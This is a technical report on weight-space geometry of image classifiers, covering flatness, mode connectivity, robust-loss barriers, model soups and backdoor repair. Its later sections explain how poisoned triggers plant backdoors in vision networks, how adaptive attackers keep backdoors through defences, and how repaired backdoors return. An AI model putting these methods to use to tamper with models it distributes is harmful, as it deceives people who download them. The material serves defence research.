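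We can therefore tell the two cases apart by measuring how much the loss actually rises. Increasing or decreasing the last layer's weights by 5% leaves the loss near zero if $z = 20$, but increasing them by 5% raises the loss from 20 to 21 if $z = -20$. Stutz and colleagues' measures reflect this kind of change, while the trace of the Hessian does not.

Looking at more than one layer helps too. Walter and colleagues argue that the last layer is enough because, in a ReLU network, each earlier layer inherits its curvature from the last. They also measured four earlier layers of a WideResNet-28-4, one at a time, and found the same rise and fall. But measuring layers one at a time leaves out how changes in two layers interact. Take a network with two weights and $z = abx$. For a confidently wrong prediction on a positive input $x$, the Hessian over $a$ and $b$ is nearly

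$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & -x \\ -x & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The loss has zero curvature along each weight separately, so the trace of its Hessian is zero. But the Hessian's eigenvalues are $x$ and $-x$, so the loss curves upward in one direction and downward in another. When the network's prediction is confident and correct, all four entries of the Hessian are close to zero.

### Networks that are robust but not flat

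If relative sharpness is a good guide to robustness, adversarially trained networks should have lower relative sharpness. Walter and colleagues compared a normally trained ResNet-18 with one trained adversarially at 8/255. The loss stayed nearly constant over a region about 20 times wider in the adversarially trained network, but the trace of its Hessian was slightly higher, at 1.0 compared with 0.6. They attribute this to the adversarially trained network's lower confidence.

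Walter and colleagues also attacked WideResNets that had been adversarially trained with perturbation limits from 1/255 to 8/255. Sharpness began to fall later in the attack for networks trained with larger limits. Under a 20-step attack at 12/255, networks trained at more than 5/255 stayed in sharp regions throughout. A 50-step attack at 24/255 reached the valley in more networks, but not all. Ending an attack in a sharp region can therefore be a good sign, since it may mean that the attack failed to make the network confident in a wrong answer.

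Making the loss smoother over inputs may even make it less flat over weights, and so harm performance. Walter and colleagues give this as the conclusion of *Relationship between nonsmoothness in adversarial training, constraints of attacks, and flatness in the input space*, in which Kanai and colleagues (2023) studied both kinds of smoothness.

A linear classifier with one input shows one way this can happen. Suppose the two classes are at $x = 1$ and $x = -1$, and compare two classifiers whose leads for the correct class at $x = 1$ are 2 and 10. The classifier with a lead of 2 changes its output more gently as $x$ varies, but it is less certain. Its confidence factor is 0.21, compared with 0.00009 for the other. The steeper classifier's weights are five times as large, which multiplies its relative sharpness by 25, but its smaller confidence factor still makes its relative sharpness about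 90 times lower. Both classifiers change their prediction at $x = 0$, so they are equally robust.

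## Paths between trained networks and the barrier in robust loss

Flatness describes the loss close to one trained network. The region between two networks can be just as informative, and researchers usually explore it by looking for a path through weight space along which the loss stays low. They call it mode connectivity when such a path joins two separately trained networks. A "mode" is a set of weights at which training has settled.

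Garipov and colleagues published such paths in 2018 in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, as did Draxler and colleagues in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*. According to Tatro, Chen and colleagues (2020) in *Optimizing Mode Connectivity via Neuron Alignment*, Garipov's group fitted Bezier curves and Draxler's used the nudged elastic band, a method chemists use to trace the course of a reaction. Later work on robustness mostly uses the Bezier curve.

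### A curve with one trainable point

Let $w_1$ and $w_2$ be the weights of the two networks. The quadratic Bezier curve between them is

$$\phi(t) = (1-t)^2\, w_1 + 2t(1-t)\,\theta + t^2\, w_2, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1.$$

It starts at $w_1$, ends at $w_2$ and bends toward $\theta$, the control point, which is a third complete set of weights. At the midpoint, $t = 0.5$, the weights are

$$\phi(0.5) = \tfrac14 w_1 + \tfrac12 \theta + \tfrac14 w_2,$$

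so the control point counts for as much as both trained networks together. At $t = 0.1$, the mixture is 81% $w_1$, 18% $\theta$ and 1% $w_2$. The curve generally doesn't pass through $\theta$, which may be a poor network itself.

Only the control point is trained. Each step works as follows.

1. Pick a random $t$ between 0 and 1 and build the network with weights $\phi(t)$.
2. Calculate the gradient $g$ of that network's loss on a batch of images.
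3. Update the control point by $\theta \leftarrow \theta - 2\eta\, t(1-t)\, g$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The factor $2t(1-t)$ is the share of $\theta$ in the mixture.

Over many steps, this lowers the average loss along the curve. (Strictly, one would weight each part of the curve by its length. Picking $t$ uniformly is a simplification that makes the calculation practical.)

The control point has as many parameters as a whole network, and finding it can take as long as training one. Tatro and colleagues trained their networks for 250 epochs and their curves for another 250. A low-loss curve shows that a low-loss path exists between the two networks, but an optimiser with a great deal of freedom had to search for it. The search doesn't always succeed. In *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity*, Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2025) say that existing methods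 do not reliably connect independently trained networks, and that most tests have used a narrow set of architectures, such as VGG and ResNet.

### Straight paths and matched units

A straight path, $w(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)w_1 + \alpha w_2$, has no control point and needs no training, so it is a much stricter test. Its loss barrier measures how far the loss rises along the way. Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026), in *BUMP*, define the barrier as

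$$\max_{\alpha}\, L(w(\alpha)) - \tfrac12\left(L(w_1) + L(w_2)\right)$$

for two ends with about the same loss. *REPAIR* (2022) instead compares each point with the weighted average $(1-\alpha)L(w_1) + \alpha L(w_2)$. The choice matters when the ends differ. If the loss falls in a straight line from 10 at one end to 2 at the other, the first formula gives a barrier of 4 and the second gives none, although there is no hill in either case.

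The network with two ReLU units from the start of this report shows how a barrier can arise between two networks that compute the same function. With $(b_1, b_2, a_1, a_2) = (2, -1, 3, 1)$, its outputs are 6 at $x = 1$ and 1 at $x = -1$. If these are the target outputs and the loss is the mean squared error, this network has a loss of zero, and so does the network with its units swapped, $(-1, 2, 1, 3)$. Halfway along the straight line between them, the outputs are 2 and 0, so the loss is $(16 + 1)/2 = 8.5$.

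A curve with the control point $(2.5, 2.5, 2, 2)$ does much better, and its loss never rises above 0.61. Its midpoint is $(1.5, 1.5, 2, 2)$, where the outputs are 6 and 0. But no path can keep the peak below 0.5. On any path, $b_1$ has to go from positive to negative, and at $b_1 = 0$ the first unit's output is always zero. The second unit can respond to $x = 1$ or to $x = -1$ but not to both, so one of the two outputs must be 0. Spare units make networks easier to connect. Here, a third unit would remove the obstacle because it could reproduce the output of one unit while that unit's weights changed sign.

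The other remedy is to match the units by reordering those of the second network so that each has the same position as the most similar unit of the first. In the example, this turns the second network back into the first, and the path shrinks to a point. Separately trained networks are never exact copies, so suppose instead that the second network is $(-1, 1.5, 1, 4)$, which also gives the right answers. Before matching, the loss at the midpoint of the straight line is 10.1. Matching changes the second network to $(1.5, -1, 4, 1)$ and reduces the midpoint loss to 0.008.

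In real networks, nobody knows in advance which units correspond. Tatro and colleagues run a sample of training images through both networks and record every unit's output. In each layer, they calculate the correlation between every unit of one network and every unit of the other, then use a standard algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation. They reorder the second network's units to match and train the Bezier curve as before.

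On CIFAR-10 with ordinary training, this improved the weakest point of the curve. The table gives test accuracy on unmodified images.

| Network | Weights | Average of the ends | Lowest on the unmatched curve | Lowest on the matched curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyTen | 0.09 million | 89.0% | 82.8% | 87.8% |
| ResNet32 | 0.47 million | 92.9% | 89.1% | 92.2% |
| GoogLeNet | 10.24 million | 93.4% | 92.1% | 93.1% |

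Matching helped most in the smallest network, as expected from the argument about spare units. Tatro and colleagues also prove that matching lowers an upper bound on the average loss along the curve. The accuracies are better evidence that matching helps, because a lower upper bound doesn't guarantee a lower loss, and the theorem covers a kind of matching that worked less well in their experiments than matching by correlation.

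*Git Re-Basin* (2022) reported that matching units removed the barrier in standard loss along straight paths between networks trained on MNIST and between large ResNets trained on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, matching reduced the barrier by 67%. One of the paper's three matching methods compares the weights directly instead of the units' outputs, and runs in seconds.

These results depend heavily on network width (the number of units per layer). Kiss and colleagues point out that the original demonstration needed networks 16 to 32 times wider than usual. In their experiments with ResNet-20, the barrier stayed large after matching at both normal and double width. Franke, Heinrich and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin*, could not reproduce a zero barrier with fully connected networks on CIFAR-10. In *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal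 Orthogonality* (2026), newer matching methods beat plain averaging in every setting but only partly closed the gap to the original networks.

Averaging also reduces the variance of the units' outputs, and reordering the units cannot fix this. If two matched units have outputs of equal variance and a correlation of 0.4, the average of the outputs has only 70% of that variance, and the signal can fade from layer to layer. *REPAIR* corrects for this by renormalising the units' outputs, which made straight paths between matched networks work for more kinds of network.

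Even an imperfect match reflects a real correspondence between the two networks. In networks 16 times the normal width, Kiss and colleagues moved each network's weights 10% of the way toward its matched partner, and test accuracy rose by 0.18 points on average. Moving toward the unmatched partner lowered accuracy by 0.07 points, and moving the same distance in a random direction made almost no difference. The match also seems to form early. In *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024), a match calculated at the end of training also removed the barrier between the two networks' checkpoints from nearly every earlier epoch.

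*Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) notes that straight paths of low loss also connect two networks without matching if the networks share the early part of their training. The experiments on robust loss below use networks trained independently from the start.

### The barrier in robust loss

A path with low standard loss can have high robust loss. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness*, tested this with VGG networks on CIFAR-10. They connected three kinds of pair: two ordinary networks, an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one, and two adversarially trained networks. For each pair, they trained a Bezier curve for 100 epochs on unmodified training images, without matching the two networks' units. They then attacked the nine networks at $t = 0.1, 0.2, \dots, 0.9$ with ten-step PGD at 8/255 on the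 whole test set.

The standard loss showed no barrier for any pair. When only one end was adversarially trained, the standard loss was higher toward that end, because adversarial training reduces accuracy on unmodified images somewhat. The robust loss on the same curves had a barrier for every pair, and it was most obvious when at least one end was adversarially trained. Between two adversarially trained networks, all the standard measurements looked normal, but the networks along the curve were less robust than either end. Zhao and colleagues found similar barriers on CIFAR-100 for the two kinds of pair they tried there.

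The barrier in robust loss between two ordinary networks has little practical meaning. At a perturbation size of 8/255, such networks usually misclassify almost every attacked image, so a higher robust loss along the path between them mostly means more confidence in wrong answers. Adversarially trained networks classify some attacked images correctly, so a barrier between two of them can mean a loss of robustness.

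### Is the barrier a cost of robustness?

Zhao and colleagues interpret the barrier between an ordinary and a robust network as geometric evidence for the "no free lunch" hypothesis, which holds that robustness always has some additional downside, such as lower accuracy on unmodified images. Their experiment doesn't support such a strong conclusion.

The training of these curves did not reward robustness. Half of the midpoint's weights come from a control point trained only on unmodified images, and networks trained that way have almost no robustness. The loss of robustness along the curve may therefore result from how the curve was trained, regardless of the loss landscape between its two ends.

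In an appendix, Zhao and colleagues describe an experiment that distinguishes between these possibilities. They kept the same kinds of network pairs and the same family of curves, but trained the control point adversarially. At each step, they picked $t$, used PGD to perturb the images against the network at $\phi(t)$, and updated $\theta$ to lower the loss on the perturbed images.

| Ends of the curve | Robust loss, curve trained on standard loss | Robust loss, curve trained on robust loss |
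|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary networks | Hill, less pronounced | No barrier |
| One ordinary, one adversarially trained | Clear hill | Barrier remains |
| Two adversarially trained networks | Clear hill | No barrier |

In the last row, whether there is a barrier depends on the loss used to train the curve. Robust networks can be connected through other robust networks, but training the curve on the standard loss does not push the optimiser towards such a path. Wang, Li and Liu (2023), in *Robust Mode Connectivity-Oriented Adversarial Defense*, saw the same contrast between two PreResNet110 networks, each trained against a different type of attack.

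The mixed pair is the best remaining case for the claim that robustness involves a trade-off, because its barrier remained after the curve was trained adversarially. Part of that barrier is inevitable, since the ordinary end is not robust and the robust loss must rise somewhere on any continuous path from the robust end. A rise is informative only if it exceeds the ordinary end's robust loss or the weighted average of the two ends' robust losses. Even if a curve with one control point shows such a rise, a path with more bends might avoid it, or matching the networks' units first might lower it. Zhao and colleagues tried neither for this pair.

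Inferring the no-free-lunch hypothesis from a barrier also leaves a logical gap. The hypothesis concerns whether any setting of the weights does well on both unmodified and attacked images, while a barrier lies on the route between two particular settings, so the hypothesis could be true without a barrier, or false despite one.

- A barrier without a cost: the two swapped networks above compute the same function. They are equally accurate and equally robust, so there is nothing to trade off between them, but the straight path has a large barrier, and with only two units every path has some barrier.
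- A cost without a barrier: in logistic regression, as Liu and colleagues point out, both the standard loss and the robust loss are convex functions of the weights. On a straight path between any two classifiers, neither loss can rise above the weighted average of its values at the ends. In the toy problem used earlier to analyse sharpness-aware minimisation, the weight on the robust input should be 14.7 for ordinary training and 29.4 for adversarial training. A classifier has to give up some standard loss to gain robustness, and there is no hill anywhere between the two solutions.

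The measurements do support Zhao and colleagues' narrower conclusion that a path trained on standard loss contains essentially no networks more robust than its adversarially trained ends.

### The largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian

Zhao and colleagues also measured the curvature of the loss over inputs. At each of the nine points on a curve, they held the weights fixed and calculated the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian for each test image. This eigenvalue had a strong positive correlation with the robust loss for all three kinds of pair. It followed the error rate on attacked images much less closely.

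They offer a proposition to explain the correlation. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image and $H$ is the input Hessian, a small change $\delta$ to the image gives approximately

$$\ell(x+\delta) \approx \ell(x) + g \cdot \delta + \tfrac12\, \delta^\top H \delta.$$

Suppose that $g$ points along the eigenvector of $H$ with the largest eigenvalue, $\lambda_{\max}$, and that this eigenvalue is positive. The worst change of Euclidean length $\epsilon$ then follows the same direction, and the loss rises by

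$$\epsilon \|g\| + \tfrac12 \epsilon^2 \lambda_{\max}.$$

Zhao and colleagues rely on earlier measurements by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues for the claim that gradient and eigenvector are usually well aligned.

The formula has two terms, and the eigenvalue appears in only one. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, $\|g\| = 1$ and $\lambda_{\max} = 10$, the loss rises by $0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15$. Changing one quantity at a time, a gradient five times as long increases the rise to 0.55, while tripling the eigenvalue increases it to only 0.25. So the eigenvalue can explain the robust loss along a path only if the gradient's length stays constant or changes along with the eigenvalue.

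The proof is meant to show that the length is constant. It assumes the standard loss on an image is the same at every point of the path, $\ell(w(t), x) = \text{const}$, then differentiates both sides with respect to $x$ and concludes that the gradients are equal.

This step is wrong, because two functions that agree at a single point can have different slopes there. The equation would also have to hold for every image near $x$. That stronger assumption would remove the barrier, because two networks with the same loss on every image within the attacker's reach would also have the same worst-case loss and the same input Hessian.

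Suppose a classifier has one input $x$, the correct class's score exceeds the other's by $z = 2.94 + ux$, and the loss is $\log(1 + e^{-z})$. At $x = 0$, the loss is 0.051 for any slope $u$, so a path along which only $u$ changes satisfies the assumption exactly at that input.

| | $u = 2$ | $u = 4$ |
|---|---|---|
| Loss at $x = 0$ | 0.051 | 0.051 |
| Length of the gradient | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Curvature | 0.19 | 0.76 |
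| Highest loss within a distance of 1 | 0.33 | 1.35 |

The gradient doubles although the standard loss is constant. In this example, the curvature is always 19 times the squared gradient, so the two rise together and both correlate with the robust loss. We should therefore expect a correlation like the one Zhao and colleagues found, but it doesn't show that curvature is responsible for the rise in robust loss. For $u = 2$, the gradient term in the formula contributes 0.10 of the rise and the curvature term contributes 0.095.

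The approximation is also poor for attacks this strong. For $u = 4$, it predicts a robust loss of 0.63, less than half the true value. The proof also assumes a Euclidean limit on the attack, for which the best step is in the direction of $g$. The experiments instead limit the change to each pixel value, for which the best step is $\epsilon\,\text{sign}(g)$. This step can point in quite a different direction from $g$, so the attack may not follow the top eigenvector even when the gradient aligns with it.

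The relationship would also not carry over to networks with very different confidence. Multiplying the logits by 10 in the example with $u = 2$ lowers the curvature at $x = 0$ from 0.19 to practically zero, but raises the highest loss for an attack of length 2 from 1.35 to 10.6. Walter and colleagues' scaled networks had the same weakness. The networks on one of Zhao and colleagues' curves have similar standard losses, which is probably one reason the correlation is so high.

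With only nine points across a single barrier, almost any quantity that peaks near the middle will correlate with the robust loss. A better test would also record the length of the gradient at those points, and would compare networks from many paths that have similar gradient lengths but different eigenvalues. If the more curved networks had higher robust loss, curvature would matter independently of gradient length.

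### Matching the units of robust networks

Tatro and colleagues applied their matching method to adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and trained the curves adversarially too. Without matching, both standard and robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 dropped along the curve. With matching, standard accuracy dropped much less or not at all, and robust accuracy dropped considerably less. At the midpoint of the matched ResNet32 curve, robust accuracy was slightly higher than at the ends. The GoogLeNet curves overfitted during adversarial training, so the team stopped training them after about 20 epochs.

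Tatro and colleagues conclude that the barrier Zhao and colleagues reported between robust networks is mostly a by-product of how the units are numbered, but the two groups observed different barriers. Zhao and colleagues found theirs on curves trained on the standard loss, and it vanished when they trained the curve adversarially, without matching the units. Tatro and colleagues found theirs on curves that were already adversarially trained.

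It isn't clear why an adversarially trained curve had a barrier in one study and not in the other. The choice of networks may be part of the reason. Zhao and colleagues used VGG networks, whereas two of Tatro and colleagues' three designs were small. Small networks have fewer spare units, so the numbering may matter more. But GoogLeNet has over 10 million weights, and its unmatched curve on CIFAR-100 also had a barrier in robust accuracy. Training all four designs on the same dataset with the same settings would help settle the question.

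Together, the two studies show that robust networks can be connected by curves of low robust loss. It is still unknown whether straight paths can connect them too. No published experiment up to 2026 appears to have matched the units of two networks adversarially trained independently of each other and then joined them by a straight path of low robust loss. *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* (2025) likewise describes work on straight paths only for ordinary networks, and for robust networks it cites only the curves of Tatro and colleagues.

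In *Seasoning Model Soups for Robustness to Adversarial and Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023), straight lines in weight space connect networks that are robust to different types of attack. These networks were all fine-tuned from a single robust one, so they share most of their training and their units do not need to be matched.

Franke and colleagues tested the robustness of averages of matched, independently trained networks, but the networks had ordinary training. They trained 1,600 fully connected networks on CIFAR-10, matched them in pairs and averaged the weights of each pair. They then repeated this with the resulting networks, merging up to eight originals into one. They attacked the results with FGSM and with DeepFool, a method that searches for a small change that flips the prediction. The merged networks were less accurate than the originals when the perturbation limit was below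 about 0.01, but more accurate above it, and this advantage grew with the number of networks merged.

This is weak evidence about robust loss. Neither attack is as demanding as PGD with many steps or AutoAttack. Merging also made the weights smaller and lowered an upper bound on how fast the output can change with the input, partly because averaging shortens vectors that point in different directions. If two matched units have weight vectors of the same length at an angle of 60 degrees, their average is only 87% as long. L2 regularisation, which also keeps weights small, gave more robustness than merging over nearly the whole range of limits, so the gain from merging may have little to do with the region between the two networks.

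A straight path of low robust loss would be harder to find than one of low standard loss. The robust loss is never below the standard loss, so any path with low robust loss also has low standard loss. In networks of normal width, the standard loss usually rises along the straight path even after the units are matched, so very wide networks are the obvious place to look. One would train two of them adversarially from different starting weights, match their units, correct the normalisation of the averaged networks and run a fresh attack at each point along the line. Matching the units on attacked images as well as unmodified ones would also be worthwhile, since units that respond alike to ordinary photographs may respond differently under attack.

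## Averaging networks and choosing points on a path

Every point on a path through weight space is a complete network, so anyone who has found a path can pick a network from it. Some points are better than either end, for example because they resist more kinds of attack. Finding such a point reveals more about the loss landscape than finding a path does, but only if the network also outperforms those produced by simpler uses of the same data and computation. Otherwise, extra training or averaging might explain the improvement just as well.

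### Repairing tampered networks

In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a small pattern, called the trigger, to some training images and changes their labels to a chosen class. The trained network then classifies ordinary images normally but assigns almost any image with the trigger to that class. This is a risk for people who download trained networks, because they can't see the backdoor unless they know the trigger.

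Zhao and colleagues, who found the barrier in robust loss, also used Bezier curves to remove backdoors. They put a white block in the corner of 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images, relabelled those images as one class and trained two VGG networks on the result. The networks classified 85% and 87% of clean images correctly, and adding the block made them predict the chosen class at least 98% of the time. The defender has both networks and a few clean images. They use those images to train a curve between the networks, then pick a point on the curve near one end.

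| Repair (VGG, CIFAR-10) | Clean accuracy, 2,500 images | Attack success, 2,500 images | Clean accuracy, 50 images | Attack success, 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path, $t = 0.1$ | 88% | 1.1% | 63% | 2.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 84% | 1.5% | 46% | 2.8% |
| Pruning, then fine-tuning | 88% | 43% | 81% | 82% |
| New network from scratch | 50% | 0.4% | 20% | 2.1% |

Fine-tuning removed this backdoor about as well as the path did, but it lowered accuracy. Pruning, which deletes the filters that seem to matter least, preserved accuracy but left much of the backdoor in place. Results differed for other networks. For a ResNet on images of house numbers (SVHN), a path and fine-tuning both gave 89% accuracy with 250 clean images, but the trigger still worked on 63% of images after fine-tuning, compared with 4.3% on the path. For a ResNet on CIFAR-10, again with 250 images, the path had lower attack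 success (2.3% against 20%) but lower accuracy (77% against 83%).

A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure attack success, which makes it hard to choose $t$. Zhao and colleagues report results at 0.1, 0.2 or 0.7, depending on the network and dataset. They suggest choosing a point whose clean accuracy is 6 points below that of the ends. The network in the first row of the table is more accurate than both ends, so a defender who followed this rule would have chosen a different, less accurate network. The learning rate for fine-tuning is hard to choose for the same reason. With 1,000 clean images, a low learning rate gave higher accuracy than the path but left attack success at about 40%.

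Surprisingly, the repaired network at $t = 0.1$ is still 81% the first backdoored network. Random changes to the weights don't repair the network. When Zhao and colleagues added noise about as large as the difference between the two networks, clean accuracy fell to 21–24% but attack success stayed above 90%.

The repair may happen because the trigger's signal fades from layer to layer. The control point trains only on clean images, so its training favours preserving ordinary features but not the response to the trigger. If each of this VGG's 16 layers passed on 81% of the trigger's signal and nothing else restored it, only $0.81^{16}$, or about 3%, would reach the output. Real networks are not this simple, and normalisation layers could undo much of the fading. Starting the control point from a backdoored network instead of from random weights would test this explanation. If the backdoor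 then survived much further along the curve, fading would be a large part of the repair.

The method also works with a single tampered network. The defender fine-tunes a copy of it on clean data, then connects the original to the copy. In Zhao and colleagues' example, the trigger had stopped working by $t = 0.25$ on a curve trained with 250 images. But the fine-tuned copy had no working backdoor either and was more accurate on clean images, so choosing a point along the path had no advantage over using the copy.

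Zhao and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the defence. This attacker trains a curve between two backdoored networks on poisoned data, adjusts the two networks as well until the trigger works along the whole curve, and releases only those two networks. The defender then trained a new curve between them on 2,500 clean images. The network at $t = 0.27$ on this curve had 90% clean accuracy and 3.8% attack success, compared with 88% and 4.1% for fine-tuning. The backdoor persisted further along the curve than before, but most points between $t = 0.25$ and $t = 0.75$ were free of it.

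This is a fairly weak test, because the defender discards the attacker's control point and trains a new one. A stronger attacker would simulate the defence by repeatedly training curves on clean data and adjusting the endpoints so that the backdoor survives on those curves.

The same repair works against error injection, in which the attacker changes the stored weights, for example by flipping bits in memory. Zhao and colleagues changed the weights of two networks so that four chosen images received wrong labels. This lowered clean accuracy from 88% to 78% in one network and from 86% to 75% in the other. A curve trained on only 50 clean images removed all four errors at $t = 0.1$ and restored accuracy to 88%. Fine-tuning also removed the errors but reached only 82%. With 2,500 images, the path network reached 92%, higher than either network before the attack, so some of its advantage must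 come from the additional data or from averaging.

### Backdoors that return

Later studies have reported less encouraging results for repairs that use a little clean data. *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* (2023) compared several newer methods on BadNets, the kind of backdoor that Zhao and colleagues had used. A pruning method left attack success between 97% and 100%. Another method, I-BAU, lowered it to 5% when the attacker had poisoned 5% of the training images, but only to 50% when 0.5% were poisoned. The paper's own method, which pushes the last layer away from its backdoored weights during fine-tuning, left attack success at 5.5% or lower.

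Even a low attack success rate may not last. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) took networks repaired by five methods and trained them for five more epochs on 1,000 images, a few of which had the trigger (fewer than 25 when 5% of CIFAR-10 had originally been poisoned). The backdoor quickly came back after every repair, to an average attack success of about 82% for a pruning method and 85% for feature shift tuning. A network that had never had the backdoor did not learn it from the same images, so the repaired networks must have kept some of it.

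The only kind of repair that lasted was fine-tuning on images with the real trigger and correct labels. When Min and colleagues did this to a backdoored ResNet-18, attack success averaged 1.3%, and it was still only 2.2% after the extra training. A real defender can't do this because they don't have the trigger.

The attacker may not need to change the repaired network. Min and colleagues trained a small generator to alter each triggered image by up to 16/255, so that the repaired network responded as its retrained copy did. In effect, a change in the input replaces a change in the weights. The altered images raised attack success by 66 points on average but had little effect on a network without the backdoor, so they are not ordinary adversarial examples. The attacker still needs a retrained copy to build the generator. Attack success averaged 32% when the network had been repaired by a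 different method from the one used to build the generator.

Min and colleagues explain the relapse using straight paths between the backdoored network and each repaired one, where each point is an average of the two networks' weights. For most repairs, the trigger worked on over 20% of images again once the backdoored network contributed more than half of the average. For the repair that used the real trigger, the trigger worked on 2% of images or fewer until that share passed 80%. They conclude that ordinary repairs stop too close to the backdoored network.

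They also conclude that the two networks lie in separate basins with a barrier between them, but their measurements don't show this. They plot the share of triggered images on which the attack fails. This share is near 0% at the backdoored network and near 100% at the repaired one, so it has to rise along any path between them. It also can't exceed 100%, so the curve can't have a peak well above the repaired end.

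Path-aware minimisation, their own repair, follows from this explanation. It needs imitation triggers, which another method reconstructs from the backdoored network. For each batch, it moves the weights a fixed distance back toward the backdoored network, calculates the gradient there on clean images and on correctly labelled images with imitation triggers, and applies that gradient to the original weights. This resembles sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), except that the temporary step is always toward the backdoored network.

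For the ResNet-18, average attack success was 2.2% after this repair and 4.6% after the extra training, while clean accuracy fell from 94.6% to 92.7%. On Tiny-ImageNet, attack success rose from 1.6% to 7.5%. Min and colleagues used different step sizes for different backdoors on CIFAR-10, which a defender wouldn't know how to do. However, they report that results vary little once the step is large enough.

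Other repairs have targeted flatness. *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks* (2024) reports that backdoored networks settle in sharper minima than clean ones, and removes backdoors by moving the weights to a smoother region. However, flatter weights do not guarantee a lasting repair, since fine-tuning with SAM was one of the five methods whose repairs Min and colleagues undid.

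Min and colleagues did not test repair by Bezier curve. Their explanation suggests that the backdoor should return easily after such a repair, at least at $t = 0.1$, where the weights still come mostly from the backdoored network. Retraining networks from several values of $t$ on the same 1,000 images would show whether the backdoor returns faster near the ends of the curve.

### Paths trained against several kinds of attack

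Picking points on an ordinary path does little to defend against adversarial examples. Zhao and colleagues averaged the outputs of randomly chosen networks on a curve between two ordinary networks, then attacked this ensemble with images made to fool the network at one end of the curve. Attack success fell only from 85% to 79%, even though the attacker knew nothing about the other networks.

Wang and colleagues instead trained the curve itself on images attacked in several ways at once. A network trained against one kind of attack is often weak against others. Besides the usual limit of 8/255 and a Euclidean limit, they set an $\ell_1$ limit, which applies to the sum of the absolute changes. An $\ell_1$ limit of 12, for example, lets an attacker change 12 pixel values from 0 to 1, which the other limits used here don't allow.

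Their method, robust mode connectivity, starts with two networks trained against different kinds of attack. It then searches for a control point $\theta$ that solves

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{t}\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \sum_{i} \max_{\delta \in \Delta_i} \ell(\phi(t); x+\delta, y),$$

where $\phi(t)$ is the network at point $t$ on the curve and $\Delta_i$ is the set of changes that the $i$-th limit allows. In practice, they don't add up the losses from separate attacks. At each step of a single attack, they try a move under every limit and keep the one that raises the loss most. Finally, they choose the point on the curve whose lowest accuracy across the attacks is highest.

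The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under three PGD attacks, with perturbations limited to 8/255, Euclidean length 1 and $\ell_1$ length 12. Joint training trains a single network with the same combined attack. The last column counts an image only if the network withstands all three attacks on it.

| Training | Attacks in training | 8/255 | Euclidean | $\ell_1$ | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
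| Ordinary adversarial training | 8/255 | 49.03% | 29.66% | 16.61% | 21.85% |
| Joint training | 8/255, Euclidean | 48.57% | 45.92% | 35.64% | 34.37% |
| One curve | 8/255, Euclidean | 48.19% | 48.63% | 38.05% | 36.30% |
| Joint training | All three | 40.14% | 48.58% | 47.50% | 38.35% |
| Two rounds of curves | All three | 46.21% | 51.86% | 46.23% | 41.47% |

Wang and colleagues emphasise the lowest accuracy across the attacks used in training. By that measure, the curve improves on joint training by 2.3 points for two kinds of attack, and the repeated procedure improves on joint training by 6.1 points for all three. They consider this measure essentially the same as counting images that withstand every attack. But the repeated procedure's gain is only 3.1 points in the last column, which gives the accuracy when an attacker may use any of the three attacks on each image.

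The curves also need more training. Wang and colleagues say every method takes 200 epochs, but they count parallel training only once. Training two end networks for 150 epochs each and a curve for 50 takes 350 epochs in total. The repeated procedure trains three networks, connects them with two curves, trains two more networks from points on those curves, and connects these with a final curve. Each of these eight steps takes 50 epochs, for a total of 400. A shorter version retrains one network for five epochs against each of the other attacks instead of training three from scratch, and reaches 42.03% in the last column.

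The paper argues that the curve helps by searching a larger part of weight space. For all three attacks, the chosen point is $t = 0.93$, a mixture of 86% one end network, 13% the control point and less than 1% the other end network. The extra training and a mild averaging effect might therefore account for much of the gain. Running joint training for 400 epochs, with early stopping and stochastic weight averaging, would test this. AutoAttack would also be a better test than PGD. The paper doesn't mention using held-out images to choose $t$, and choosing it on the test images would slightly inflate the results.

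### Soups of related networks

A model soup is a weighted average of several networks' weights. In *Seasoning Model Soups for Robustness to Adversarial and Natural Distribution Shifts*, Croce, Rebuffi and colleagues made soups from networks that are robust to different attacks. They trained a WideResNet-28-10 against one kind of attack on CIFAR-10 and then fine-tuned copies of it against the others for 10 epochs. If $w_\infty$ is the original network and $w_{\infty \to 1}$ is a copy fine-tuned against $\ell_1$ attacks, a soup has the weights

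$$a\, w_\infty + (1-a)\, w_{\infty \to 1}.$$

Lowering $a$ from 1 to 0 gradually reduces robustness at 8/255 and increases robustness to $\ell_1$ attacks. Changing this balance requires no further training, whereas joint training requires a new run for each balance.

The shared starting network matters because brief fine-tuning leaves most units in their original roles, so averaging works without matching units across networks first. The starting network must also be robust, because brief adversarial fine-tuning does not work well on an ordinary network. The soups are therefore evidence about the region around one robust network, not the region between robust networks trained independently.

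Joint training is still better when a network must withstand every attack. On CIFAR-10, the best soup from three networks correctly classified 42.0% of images under all three attacks, compared with 47.2% for joint training. That soup used only two of the three networks, those for 8/255 and for $\ell_1$ attacks. These results are not comparable with those of Wang and colleagues, whose Euclidean limit was twice as large.

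Some soups are more robust than a specialised network to the attack that network was trained against. On CIFAR-10, mixing 10% of a copy fine-tuned against Euclidean attacks into the original network increased its robustness at 8/255. On ImageNet, the best value of $a$ was above 1, so the best network lay beyond the original, in the direction away from the fine-tuned copy. In both cases, adversarial training had not reached the most robust point on the line.

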